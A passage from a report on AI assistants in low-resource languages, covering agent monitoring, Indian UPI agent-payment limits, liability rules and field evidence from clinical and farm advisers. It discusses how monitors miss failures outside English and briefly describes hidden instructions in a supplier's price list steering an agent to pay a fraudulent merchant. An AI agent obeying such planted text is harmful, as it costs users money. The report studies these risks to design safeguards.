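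Those figures make the behaviour look more stable than it is. Records of unrelated tasks agree more than half the time by chance because there are only a few tools to choose from. Correcting for this reduces the 71–73% range to roughly a fifth of that. But different steps can still lead to the right answer, and the study found that similar steps did not reliably indicate similar accuracy.

Much of the difference comes from agents translating the task into English first. When Mukherjee and colleagues told two of the models to reason in the language of the task, the models did so less than 1% of the time in languages with non-Latin scripts. A reviewer who reads only English could therefore follow much of the agent's reasoning, but a translation error can cause a failure that never appears in the English logs.

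Caciolai and colleagues found that agents spend a larger share of their calls looking things up in languages other than English, so a monitor that treats English behaviour as normal will raise false alarms in those languages. If English orders usually take five steps, an alarm set at ten could go off constantly in Telugu. The provider should set such limits from real records in each language. Rules about consequences, such as who may receive money and how much, can be the same in every language.

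In the same study, the software that extracted steps from the log files required a fixed format, and it found no readable steps in 76% of one model's runs. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised that model's measured accuracy 26-fold, mainly by making its output readable. Two empty records also counted as a perfect match, so the model at first appeared to be the most consistent in the study. A monitor should treat a record it cannot read as unknown and pass it to a person.

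Monitoring an agent requires reading what it writes as well as watching its actions. If a scammer uses an agent to write to Amina's customers while posing as her bank, the action is just `send_message`, and the harm is in the Yoruba text. An assistant that gives farming advice may take no actions, so there are only its words to check.

### A monitoring system for Amina's assistant

None of these studies tests a complete monitoring system in a low-resource language. A provider could build one from the parts, in six steps:

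1. **Keep a full log.** The application records the voice note, the transcript, every tool call and result, the summary Amina heard, her answer, and the payment company's record. It also notes the language, the dialect area and the version of the model.
2. **Check each action before it happens.** Ordinary software confirms that the supplier is on Amina's list, the amount is close to her last order, and she has agreed. If a check fails, the payment waits.
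3. **Run filters and a judge on the text.** They read incoming files, outgoing messages and advice. A separate program compares the agent's final message with the payment record and flags any mismatch.
4. **Have native speakers read two groups of conversations.** One group contains those that the machines flagged. The other is a random sample of the rest, because a provider that reads only the flagged ones never learns what its machines miss.
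5. **Escalate serious cases.** A named person has the authority to freeze payments or switch off a feature, at any hour. A payment that is still pending needs an answer within minutes, while a doubtful piece of crop advice might wait until the next day.
6. **Correct the mistake and look for others like it.** Someone tells Amina what happened in spoken Yoruba. The team searches the log for other customers with the same problem, adds the case to its tests, and measures the judge's error rates again if the model has changed.

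The first two steps matter most for payments and would work in any language. For an assistant that only advises, the third and fourth matter most, so it is harder to monitor in a language that machines process poorly, though a single mistake may do less damage.

The invented error rates from earlier give a rough idea of the cost. Of 20,000 conversations a month, 400 would be harmful. The judge would flag 1,260 conversations, including 280 of the harmful ones, and miss the other 120. Reading every flagged conversation and 500 unflagged ones would cost $352 at TukaBench's rate. Those 500 would include about three of the missed cases, enough to show that the judge misses some but too few to measure how many. If a full trajectory took five times as long to read as a chat reply, the cost would be $1,760.

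One reader per conversation may not be enough for difficult cases, but each extra reader adds as much cost as the first. A provider could use one reader for most cases and add others only when money has moved or the first reader is unsure.

### Privacy and the people who do the reading

Reviewers need access to private material to do this work. Amina's log contains her suppliers, prices, and customers' addresses, and perhaps the voices of relatives who share her phone. In a small language community, the reviewer may know her or trade in the same market.

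The provider can replace names and numbers with labels such as "supplier A" before anyone reads the text. But the software that finds names may be weak in Yoruba, where names such as Ayọ̀ are also ordinary words, and a voice recording can identify a speaker without a name. Hiding names makes it harder to notice that the agent paid the wrong Tunde, so a program should compare the recipients before labels replace the names. Reviewers could handle conversations with customers from another town and get the original recording only when a complaint depends on it. Recordings need a deletion date, and customers should hear in their own language that a person may listen.

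Money is the harder obstacle. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts who work on detecting harmful content or building language tools in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. The experts were discussing social media, where nobody pays a supplier, but a provider of assistants would need many of the same people and data. They described companies that put their wealthiest markets first and had little interest in hiring annotators who knew the language and the place. A Quechua linguist said Google had proposed unpaid work, and small firms said large companies wanted their tools and datasets only if they were free.

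Researchers outside the companies struggle to get data. Platforms have restricted access to users' posts, and some researchers now depend on volunteered WhatsApp messages, which are too few to train a model. But the same restrictions can protect users' privacy. A provider could ease this conflict by paying customers for recordings they agree to share and by letting outside reviewers inspect samples on the provider's own computers.

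Filters also go out of date. One Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that hate speech around Kenya's 2007–08 election used the word *madoadoa*, meaning "spots", and that in 2022 people used a phrase from a popular song to spread hatred. Scammers can change their wording just as easily. Other experts said language-detection tools mistake mixed or romanised speech for English, so a message could go to the wrong filter.

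Hiring people does not help if they can't understand what they are reviewing. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, retells the account of Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker who moderated TikTok videos in Kenya. His queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka, which he did not understand. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had complained, and took it down if many people had reported it. Chamisa sells moderation software and so has an interest in the subject, but the account suggests that any provider could publish the share of its human reviews done by someone who speaks the language.

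## Whether users can supervise an agent, and who bears the loss

Amina can stop an order before the money leaves her account, while reviewers usually read the log afterwards. She can also catch mistakes that they can't. If she meant eight pieces and the assistant recorded ten, only she can tell that ten is wrong, because either number would look reasonable to anyone else. This is the best argument for user control, which means letting her approve the agent's actions, cap its spending and cancel its authority whenever she wants.

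The argument assumes that the user can read or hear a request for approval, understand what approving it will do, notice a mistake, and get her money back if she notices too late. The evidence below concerns agents that spend money, not assistants that only give advice, and most of it comes from payment rules rather than experiments with users.

### How UPI Circle delegates authority

India has gone further than most countries in working out how agents could make payments. Its Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money instantly between bank accounts, and the account holder normally types a PIN for each payment. In June 2026, UPI carried 22.71 billion payments worth ₹28.92 trillion, according to Outlook Business' *India Plans AI-Powered UPI Payments Framework Through Unified Agent Protocol*. The average payment was about ₹1,270, or $13.

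The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, introduced UPI Circle in August 2024 for people who rely on cash because they don't manage money through their own account. An account holder can let up to five trusted people pay from her account. NPCI's *Introduction of "UPI Circle"* (2024) describes two versions. With partial delegation, the other person starts a payment and the account holder completes it with her PIN. With full delegation, the other person starts and completes the payment, within a spending limit.

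In October 2025 NPCI opened Circle to devices and software. The rules appear in Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), a law firm's summary of the circular. If a trader in Delhi linked a shopping assistant to her account, it would work like this:

1. **Linking.** Her UPI app shows which software wants access, and she approves it with two-factor authentication. The two devices have to be close together, and a one-time password can confirm her mobile number.
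2. **Limits.** The assistant can spend at most ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month. In the first 24 hours it can spend ₹5,000 in total. She can set a lower monthly limit.
3. **Payment.** The assistant starts a payment to an Indian merchant. Her bank checks the identity of both the software and the user before releasing the money.
4. **Checking and cancelling.** She can see the payments in her app and withdraw the assistant's access at any time. Access also ends after six months without use, according to Dubey, in *UPI on Internet of Things*.

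These checks help keep strangers out, but they can't show whether the assistant understood her. If it orders ten litres of cooking oil instead of one, the request still comes from the right software on behalf of the right user, and the bank has no reason to stop it.

Software can use Circle to pay merchants but not private individuals. This makes it harder for a scammer to collect money through an agent, although some may still register as merchants. It also stops the assistant from paying a supplier who takes money into a personal account, which could rule out some of a small trader's most regular payments.

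### How Reserve Pay blocks money in advance

Reserve Pay lets a customer use her PIN to set money aside for one merchant. The merchant takes payments from that money as it delivers. In an example from Cashfree, a payments company, a customer reserves ₹10,000 and the merchant takes ₹3,000, ₹3,500 and another ₹3,500 without asking for the PIN again.

*UPI Reserve Pay*, a guide for merchants from Razorpay, another payments company, gives a maximum reserve of ₹10,000 for up to 90 days. Its suggested uses include grocery shopping by voice through an AI assistant. *NPCI Circulars*, an AI-written index, gives the same limits and adds that a customer can have only one active reserve with each merchant.

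NPCI's *Brand Guideline* requires a notification on the customer's phone whenever a merchant takes money from a reserve or the reserve changes. The customer must also be able to change or cancel the reserve from the merchant's app. The reserved money can come from a bank account, a credit card or an approved credit line, so an agent's mistake could leave the customer in debt.

An agent that misreads an order can't send reserved money to a different merchant. But Razorpay's guide lists no separate limit on each payment, so one wrong order could use up the whole reserve. Even when nothing goes wrong, reserving money leaves the user less to spend elsewhere. A trader with ₹12,000 who reserves ₹10,000 has only ₹2,000 for everything else until she changes or cancels the reserve.

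Razorpay tells merchants that Reserve Pay will "remove payment friction" and reduce abandoned purchases. Some of those purchases fail for technical reasons, which helps nobody. Others may fail because the customer notices that the total is wrong and backs out. She loses the chance to do that when the payment goes through automatically.

### The most a user could lose

Reports give the limit for agents as either ₹10,000 or ₹15,000 because they describe different tools. The ₹10,000 limit is for Reserve Pay, while ₹15,000 is Circle's monthly limit, which NPCI announced in *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024). Khaitan & Co (2026) also give ₹15,000 as the general limit for a third arrangement, recurring payments such as subscriptions.

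The table shows the most that agents could wrongly spend before the customer has to approve anything else, assuming the limits on each arrangement work independently.

| Arrangement | Maximum loss |
|---|---|
| Circle, one assistant, one month | ₹15,000 |
| Circle, one assistant, three months | ₹45,000 |
| Circle, five assistants, one month | ₹75,000 |
| Reserve Pay, one merchant, 90 days | ₹10,000 |
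| Reserve Pay, three merchants, 90 days | ₹30,000 |
| One assistant on Circle and one reserve, one month | ₹25,000 |

If Circle's monthly limit resets on the first of each month, a trader could lose more than one month's limit in three days. A trader who links an assistant on 29 September could lose ₹5,000 that day, ₹10,000 the next day and ₹15,000 on 1 October, for a total of ₹30,000.

The usual loss should be far smaller. If an assistant places ten orders a month at ₹300 each and gets one in 20 completely wrong, it wastes an average of ₹150 a month. A cap does little about these everyday mistakes, but it protects the customer against rare, large losses, such as when an agent keeps repeating an order or an attacker takes control of the agent. A limit of ₹3,500 would protect this customer, who spends ₹3,000 a month through the assistant, much better than the standard ₹15,000.

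### The pilots and the stalled protocol

Razorpay and NPCI announced a pilot with OpenAI in October 2025, and one with Anthropic followed in February 2026. In Razorpay's (2025) example of the first pilot, a customer asks ChatGPT to order ingredients for a Thai vegetable curry from the online grocer BigBasket. The agent finds the products, shows her the options and places the order after "a single confirmation". She can track the payment and withdraw the agent's authority. This first pilot uses both Circle and Reserve Pay.

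Accounts of the pilot differ on what the customer approves. According to Business Today (2025), the agent pays only after explicit approval. PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India* says users can authorise an agent in advance to make purchases within set limits. Both could be true if one approval covers several purchases. But checking a basket of groceries is much easier than deciding how far to trust an agent with future orders.

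Razorpay's announcement gives no figures on errors or complaints, and its example customer is comfortable typing a detailed request to ChatGPT. Even if such customers catch most mistakes, that is weak evidence that a trader who speaks Bhojpuri and can't read the basket would do the same. Evidence from users in rich countries is weak for the same reason, and those users are also more likely to have their own phones and enough savings to wait for a refund.

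Other companies have gone ahead with agent payments on UPI. In June 2026 the payments company Pine Labs launched P3P, a service in which the customer gives permission once and the agent chooses, negotiates and pays. ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026) quotes the company's description: "No human authentication. No interruption. No friction." The first user of P3P was Gullak, an app whose agents buy digital gold when the price reaches a target.

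NPCI's larger plan is the Unified Agent Protocol, a common system for registering agents, verifying them and recording what each one may do. Reuters reported on 1 September, in *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), that the protocol would allow small payments without approval for each one. Apetrei (2026) reports in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* that it would build on Circle and Reserve Pay, and that NPCI might change the ₹10,000 limit and the 90-day period for agents. Free Press Journal adds that NPCI was considering identity checks and audit trails, and preparing rules on who is liable.

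The launch was due on 10 September 2026, but late the night before, NPCI told payment companies that it was on hold. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) attributes this to five unnamed people, who said the protocol still needed clearance from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank. Two of them expected NPCI to spend a few more months addressing the concerns before seeking clearance again. NPCI did not respond to the newspaper. The protocol appears not to have launched since then, so as of early December the existing limits on Circle and Reserve Pay still apply.

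The protocol would not solve the important problem of mistaken orders. NPCI would check that a payment request is genuine but would not see what the agent is buying, according to Outlook Business. Only the customer and the merchant could tell that she had ordered too much oil.

### What approval asks of the user

India's safeguards depend heavily on written messages. From January 2027, banks must text customers about every electronic payment above ₹500, but can choose whether to text them about smaller ones. Small, frequent purchases such as groceries are likely to be among the first that people let agents make. An agent could therefore reach Circle's monthly limit with 50 wrong payments of ₹300 each without the bank having to text the customer about any of them.

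Reserve Pay sends a notification for every payment, but the customer has to be online and able to read it. On a shared phone, someone else may see the message first. The agent's own messages may also switch to English.

Even a customer who reads a message may not understand what she is agreeing to. DICS's *Regulatory Oversight of UPI Autopay* reports that some UPI users did not realise an ordinary payment had also set up automatic ones, and that many thought deleting an app would stop them. DICS is an exam-coaching company and gives no figures, so this is weak evidence. But the confusion is easy to imagine with Reserve Pay, because the customer uses the same PIN to buy ₹300 of groceries as to reserve ₹10,000 for the next three months. A spoken explanation such as "The shop can take up to ten thousand rupees without asking you again" could make the difference clear.

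Entering a PIN doesn't always mean that a person understands a payment or wants to make it. Scammers often trick people into giving up their codes or pressure them into approving a transfer. Reported cases of digital payment fraud in India rose from about 260,000 in 2021, according to Moneylife's *RBI's Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards*, to 2.8 million in 2025, according to Electronic Payments International. The number of payments also grew, so each payment did not necessarily become ten times riskier. These figures also concern deliberate deception, and users might find an agent's unintentional mistakes easier or harder to spot.

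Users may find it harder to notice errors as agents improve. A customer who approves 30 payments a month will see three mistakes a month if one in ten is wrong, so she has good reason to check. If only one in 300 is wrong, she will see a mistake about once every ten months, and by then she may be approving everything without listening. An app could instead ask her only about new merchants, unusual amounts and repeated orders. If three of her 30 payments meet those conditions, she will get three questions a month, each for a clear reason.

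Careful approval can't protect her from a false report afterwards, so the final message still has to come from the payment record.

A provider could measure how well its users catch mistakes by adding deliberate errors to orders in a practice account. Suppose 60 traders each place ten orders, and the assistant reads back the wrong supplier, quantity or amount in two of them. If the traders catch 72 of the 120 errors, the catch rate is 60%, and the margin of error is about nine points either way. The true margin would be wider because some traders will catch both errors and others neither.

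The provider should also count how often traders reject correct orders. It could give half the traders a written summary in English and the other half a spoken one in their own language. Some orders should come at the end of a busy day, since people may check more carefully in a test than with customers waiting.

### Comparing ways to keep the user in control

Each of these designs prevents some losses and makes its own demands on the user.

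| Design | Where it helps most | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Large or unusual payments | She may stop paying attention |
| Spending cap | Repeated errors and attacks | It allows any mistake below the cap |
| Read-back in her language | Wrong names, quantities and amounts | She may mishear it or agree out of habit |
| Delay before payment | Mistakes she notices soon afterwards | Urgent orders have to wait |
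| Trusted helper | Prompts that she can't read or judge | The helper may be away, wrong or dishonest |
| Human hotline | Stopping further losses | It usually comes after the first loss |

**Caps and cancellation** require the least skill from users once someone has set them up. Moneylife reports that the RBI has proposed a "kill switch" that would block all digital payments from an account at once. For a user with low literacy, this could be more useful than a menu of permissions, especially if she could also trigger it by phone. But a trader who used it to stop her agent would also stop her own payments.

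A read-back gives the user something to compare with what she wanted. It works best with concrete details, such as "ten pieces of blue cloth from Tunde, sixty thousand naira", and worst with a question like "Shall I go ahead?" For a large order, the assistant could ask her to repeat the amount, since a plain "yes" doesn't show that she heard it. Doing this for every small purchase would quickly become annoying.

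**A delay** helps only if the customer learns of the mistake while she can still cancel. Reuters' *India mulls payment lags, checks for senior citizens as digital fraud rises* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the RBI proposed holding certain transfers above ₹10,000 for an hour. This would not affect agents on Circle, where software can make only merchant payments of up to ₹5,000. Electronic Payments International notes that the delay would not apply to merchant payments, and these would fall below the threshold in any case. A provider could still add its own delay. A trader reordering stock for next week, for example, would lose little by waiting an hour.

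People with low literacy often already rely on **a trusted helper**. Partial delegation lets the helper start a payment, which the account holder approves with her PIN, but she may still have to take the helper's word for what she is approving. Under an RBI proposal, customers aged 70 or over and people with disabilities may need a trusted person's approval for payments above ₹50,000, unless they opt out. This threshold is ten times the largest payment an agent can make through Circle.

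When an agent can make payments, a helper who can block unusual ones but cannot start any would be safer than one who knows the PIN. But a married woman may not want her husband to see what she earns and spends, so she should be able to choose someone else, or nobody. The helper also needs a phone. Google's *Pocket Money on UPI Circle* says that in Google Pay's version of Circle, the second person needs the app registered to their own number, so a family with one phone would struggle to use it.

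A hotline helps people who notice a problem but don't know how to fix it. The person who answers needs to speak the caller's language and have the power to stop the agent. If a call centre only records complaints, the agent may make another payment while the customer waits.

For Amina, the best combination is probably a low spending cap, a spoken read-back of every order, and another check when the supplier is new or the amount is unusual. A hotline should be available whenever the agent can spend money. A delay or a helper is a sensible option, but requiring either for every cloth order would remove much of the reason to use an assistant.

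### Who pays under Indian rules

In June 2026 the RBI issued new rules on who bears the loss from fraudulent electronic payments. RBI (2026) lists versions for seven kinds of bank, all taking effect on 1 January 2027. Until then, banks follow a 2017 framework, according to TaxGuru. That framework covers payments the customer did not authorise, and the new rules also cover payments that a fraudster made with stolen details or forced the customer to approve.

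The details below come from the version for small finance banks, which the RBI issued as its *Third Amendment Directions* (2026) on responsible business conduct.

| Cause of the loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| The bank's negligence, including system faults | The bank, even if the customer never reports it |
| A fault elsewhere, such as at a payment app or telecom company | Not the customer, if she reports it within five days of the payment. After that, the bank's own policy decides |
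| The customer's negligence, such as sharing her PIN | The customer, until she reports it |
| An unauthorised payment after she has reported the fraud | The bank |

The bank has to prove that the customer is liable, which matters a great deal to someone who can't produce logs or explain what the software did. The bank must also offer ways to report fraud at any hour, including text messages and a free phone line. Each text alert must include a number that customers can reply to. These provisions have no rule on which languages the phone line must offer.

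A customer who loses money through her own negligence may get some of it back. For losses of up to ₹50,000, the scheme pays 85% of the net loss or ₹25,000, whichever is less. She must report the fraud to both her bank and the national cybercrime service within five days. She can claim only once in her life, and only for a loss in the first year of the new rules. If she lost Circle's full monthly limit of ₹15,000 to fraud, she would get back ₹12,750 and bear the other ₹2,250, but she would bear the full amount if it happened again.

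The five days start when the payment happens, not when the customer notices it. If she checks her account once a week and wrong payments are equally likely on any day, two in seven (29%) will be more than five days old when she looks. A weekly spoken summary of payments would come too late for many claims, but a summary every two or three days would leave her time to complain.

The bank can take up to 45 days to decide a domestic complaint. It must then backdate any refund to the original payment so that the customer loses no interest. But a trader can't buy stock with money she may receive next month, and the refund doesn't replace the sales she lost. For credit cards, the bank must provisionally credit the amount within five days, but she can't spend it during the investigation.

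### When nobody committed fraud

The RBI's rules don't mention AI agents, and they are poorly suited to cases where an agent makes a mistake without fraud. Suppose the Delhi trader links an assistant through Circle and asks for one litre of oil. The assistant orders ten litres from the right shop and pays within her limit. Nobody stole her details or pressured her. The bank could argue that she authorised the assistant and that the payment stayed within that authority.

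She could reasonably reply that the payment was unauthorised. The rules define an unauthorised payment as one the customer did not authorise, and they include payments caused by a deficiency "elsewhere in the system". She could argue that she authorised the purchase of one litre and that the assistant's error was such a deficiency. If the bank agreed and she complained within five days, she would owe nothing. It isn't clear whether the maker of an AI assistant would count as a third party, because the RBI's examples are companies such as payment apps and telecom operators.

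Dubey, a lawyer, writes that liability under Circle remains with the account holder. She expects disputes over whether the customer authorised a payment, whether it exceeded that permission, and whether it matched what the customer intended. NPCI requires an online way to resolve disputes, along with prompt refunds and compensation when a transaction fails. But the trader's transaction succeeded as a payment, because the money went to the shop that the assistant named and the mistake was in the order.

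Losses caused by hidden instructions are even harder to classify. If a line in a supplier's price list makes the agent buy from a fraudulent merchant, a criminal is plainly involved. But the agent used access that the customer gave it willingly, and she approved nothing under pressure. A court or the RBI might still treat this as fraud, though the definition was not written for such cases.

The rules on negligence could also hurt the people who need the most help. They count sharing a PIN as negligence, even though a trader who can't read a payment app may have no other way to use it. They also count ignoring a "specific, directed and clear" scam warning. A warning in English is hardly clear to someone who speaks only Bhojpuri, but a bank could still argue under the rules that it was.

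### The United States and Nigeria

American law protects customers less when someone they trusted misuses their card than when a thief does. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft owes at most $50. But if she lets someone use her card and that person spends more than she allowed, she generally bears the loss until she tells her bank to stop accepting the payments. If courts treated an AI agent like that person, the customer would bear the losses from its mistakes. The rule was written with people in mind, and how it applies to software is uncertain.

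The British regulator's view is that consumer law covers an agent's conduct as it covers a human's. This helps a customer when a shop's agent misleads her. It is less clear what happens when the customer's own agent misunderstands her and buys from a shop that has done nothing wrong.

Amina would depend on Nigerian rules. The country's central bank issued consumer protection regulations for financial institutions in 2019, before assistants like Xara existed. If her assistant paid for the wrong cloth, her bank could say it followed a valid instruction, the assistant's provider could blame the language model, and the supplier might already have cut the cloth. Who refunds her could depend on terms and conditions she can't read. CGAP's principle that customers should not bear the cost of a complicated system would help her only if a regulator enforced it or the provider adopted it.

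A provider could promise to refund users for mistakes first and settle with the other companies later. For an Indian service with an average order of ₹300 and one wrong order in 200, full refunds would cost about ₹1.50 per order, plus the cost of checking claims and paying some dishonest ones. At one wrong order in ten, refunds would cost ₹30 per order, giving the provider a strong reason to fix the agent before letting more people use it.

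## What services already in use show about early release

The World Bank and others who favour early release argue that people gain more from a useful tool now, if someone monitors it for problems, than from a better one in a few years. Testing this directly requires comparing two similar groups, one that gets the tool and one that waits. A chain of clinics in Nairobi has made that comparison twice, with an AI tool that advises clinicians. Services that advise the public directly reach far more people, but the evidence that they help is weaker. There is hardly any evidence on assistants that act on a person's behalf in low-resource settings.

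### Four kinds of evidence

"It works" can mean several things. The Agency Fund, which backs development projects, devised a framework that separates four of them and set it out in *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector*. The framework became a playbook in April 2026, after the Center for Global Development, a research group in Washington, brought together 30 experts to agree on standard practices. The table applies the framework to a farm adviser and to Amina's assistant.

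| Level | Question | Farm adviser | Amina's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the model respond correctly? | It names the right pest | It fills in the right supplier and amount |
| 2. Product | Do people use the product and come back? | Farmers return with new questions | Traders finish orders and place more |
| 3. User | Does it change what people think and do? | Farmers treat the crop | Traders reject a wrong order |
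| 4. Impact | Do their lives improve? | Harvests or incomes rise | Traders save time or lose less money |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) describes a hypothetical Kenyan farmer who asks an app in Kikuyu about her damaged maize. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm but recommends a spray she can't afford.

*An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, from J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, advises funders not to demand impact trials too early. This is sensible for a chatbot that few people use yet, but a service could reach millions of people while its makers still consider it too young for a trial.

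### One service at all four levels

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic patient records. Clinicians could click a button to have OpenAI's GPT-4o comment on the notes, but they still made every decision.

The model's advice was mostly good. Early in the rollout, Penda's quality team scored 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later had a panel of Kenyan doctors review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024, and found that 99% of the model's responses fitted local guidelines. Some of the errors came from unfamiliarity with the local setting. The model read "FGC",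 a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", and it flagged an oxygen reading that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

The panel also judged 7.8% of the responses harmful, about a third of them seriously so. The first audit found none. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a random sample of 100 would include none of them less than once in a thousand tries, so chance can't explain the difference. The panel probably used a broader definition of harm, since it counted some responses that endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A provider that reports "no unsafe advice" before release should therefore publish its definition and say who checked the responses.

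The product performed less well than the model. Clinicians used AI Consult in 47% of consultations during those months, and in 62% of the reviewed cases they changed nothing afterwards. In 362 cases they kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice. They adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the helpful ones. Part of that gap may come from how the panel counted, because a clinician who left a mistake in the notes after AI Consult endorsed it would appear to have adopted harmful advice.

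Penda then redesigned the tool. The version it released in January 2025 runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Penda gave this version to a random half of its clinicians. For the other half, it ran in shadow mode, recording its alerts without showing them to anyone.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Outside doctors rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Even so, the study is good evidence that AI Consult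 changed what clinicians did.

It is much less clear that patients got better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Clinicians with AI Consult again wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians worked without it.

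After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* calls this a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

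The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, though a small one is still possible. The tool may still be worth having, because it cost about four cents a patient and average spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. Penda regularly audits its clinicians, so a clinic with weaker care might benefit more, if it has the drugs and tests to act on the tool's advice. We can learn little from the trial about low-resource languages, because the notes and comments quoted in the studies are in English.

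### What Penda learned only after release

Some of AI Consult's faults appeared only when clinics used it. With many clinicians using it at once, it became so slow that its advice often arrived too late. Penda's staff discovered this by sitting with clinicians as they worked, and rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average.

More months of testing on stored records would not have taught Penda what it learned by releasing the tool. In the first month, clinicians who could see red alerts left almost as many unresolved as those who couldn't. After Penda started coaching its clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from between 35% and 40% to about 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed near 40% among those who couldn't. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the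 tool in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% lower after that.

Learning this way also carried risks. An infant with low oxygen died during the first month, after AI Consult had produced several red alerts. The software wasn't displaying alerts reliably then, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the group without access, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs in alerts that were hidden from clinicians. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. Supporters of early release can point to the young adult as someone who might have benefited, but in the infant's case the tool was already in use and its alerts still may not have reached the clinician.

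### Advice that goes straight to the public

PROMPTS, a text-message service from the Kenyan nonprofit Jacaranda Health, sends advice to pregnant women and new mothers and answers their questions. The Rockefeller Foundation, which funds Jacaranda, reports that software answers about 70% of the 10,000 to 12,000 daily questions by itself. The software passes urgent or complicated questions to about a dozen nurses. The service costs 74 cents per mother.

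Those figures imply that the nurses receive 3,000 to 3,600 questions a day, or at least 250 each. Even if all twelve worked an eight-hour shift every day, they would have less than two minutes for each question. Jacaranda's director of technology says the software sorts questions by type and urgency with 90% to 93% accuracy, which would mean it missorts roughly 700 to 1,200 a day. Most of these mistakes may be harmless, but an urgent question that the software treats as routine might never reach a nurse. The accuracy figure would be more useful if Jacaranda reported it separately for urgent questions.

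PROMPTS had already enrolled more than 750,000 women when its largest trial began in November 2021, according to *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*. An earlier version had been tested in a trial with fewer than 1,000 women at three facilities. The larger trial covered 40 health facilities and measured women's knowledge, preparedness and care. It started a year before ChatGPT appeared, so its results are probably better evidence about the messages and the nurses than about the AI that now answers most questions.

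The Rockefeller Foundation also reports that enrolled women are 20% more likely to complete at least four prenatal visits. This is a valuable change in behaviour, though it doesn't show how many mothers or babies were healthier as a result.

**FarmerChat**, from the nonprofit Digital Green, advises about 1.6 million farmers in six countries by voice, text and image. Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, goes through the four levels:

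- **Model:** In one test of crop advice, further training raised recall, a measure of how much of the correct answer the model produced, from 0.26 to above 0.5. Progress varied between crops.
- **Product:** Removing a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21%. In one partnership with a phone company, queries rose by 31% when farmers no longer paid for the data.
- **User:** In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten users said they had acted on the advice.
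- **Impact:** Randomised trials are under way.

A recall score of just over 0.5 means the advice may leave out nearly half of what a farmer should hear. To its credit, Digital Green published this score, and its experts review real conversations to improve the answers. Microsoft says studies with more than 130 farmers in Kenya and India led to changes such as letting the assistant ask a clarifying question. But high use could spread mistakes as well as help if many farmers act on incomplete advice.

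**MahaVISTAAR**, a chatbot in the Indian state of Maharashtra, takes questions by voice or text, searches sources such as research institutes, and tells farmers where each answer came from. It was downloaded more than three million times in a few months, which the World Bank calls "proof" that farmers want such advice. The downloads show interest, but they also count any farmer who tried the chatbot once and gave up.

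Bharat VISTAAR, the Indian government's national platform for farm advice, includes a voice assistant called Bharati. On 12 November 2026, the state of Telangana agreed to connect to the platform. The Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) reports targets of a state portal and Telugu app within 15 to 21 days, a WhatsApp chatbot within 45 to 60 days, and information on state schemes over the following six months to a year. The article gives no date for a test in Telugu.

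Such a test would be worth a few weeks' delay. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*, from the Indian government's think tank NITI Aayog, cites researchers who warn that many models are trained on data from industrialised farming and do worse with mixed crops and rain-fed fields. Farmers would find the resulting bad advice harder to recognise if it came in fluent Telugu.

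### Why trained people help, and why there are too few

A trained worker can examine the patient or the plant, add information the software lacks, and ignore a bad suggestion. Penda's clinicians rejected 42% of AI Consult's harmful recommendations. In the Nigerian study *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, clinicians rated health workers' answers as safer when the workers had help from a GPT model, although the clinicians agreed only moderately with one another about what was safe.

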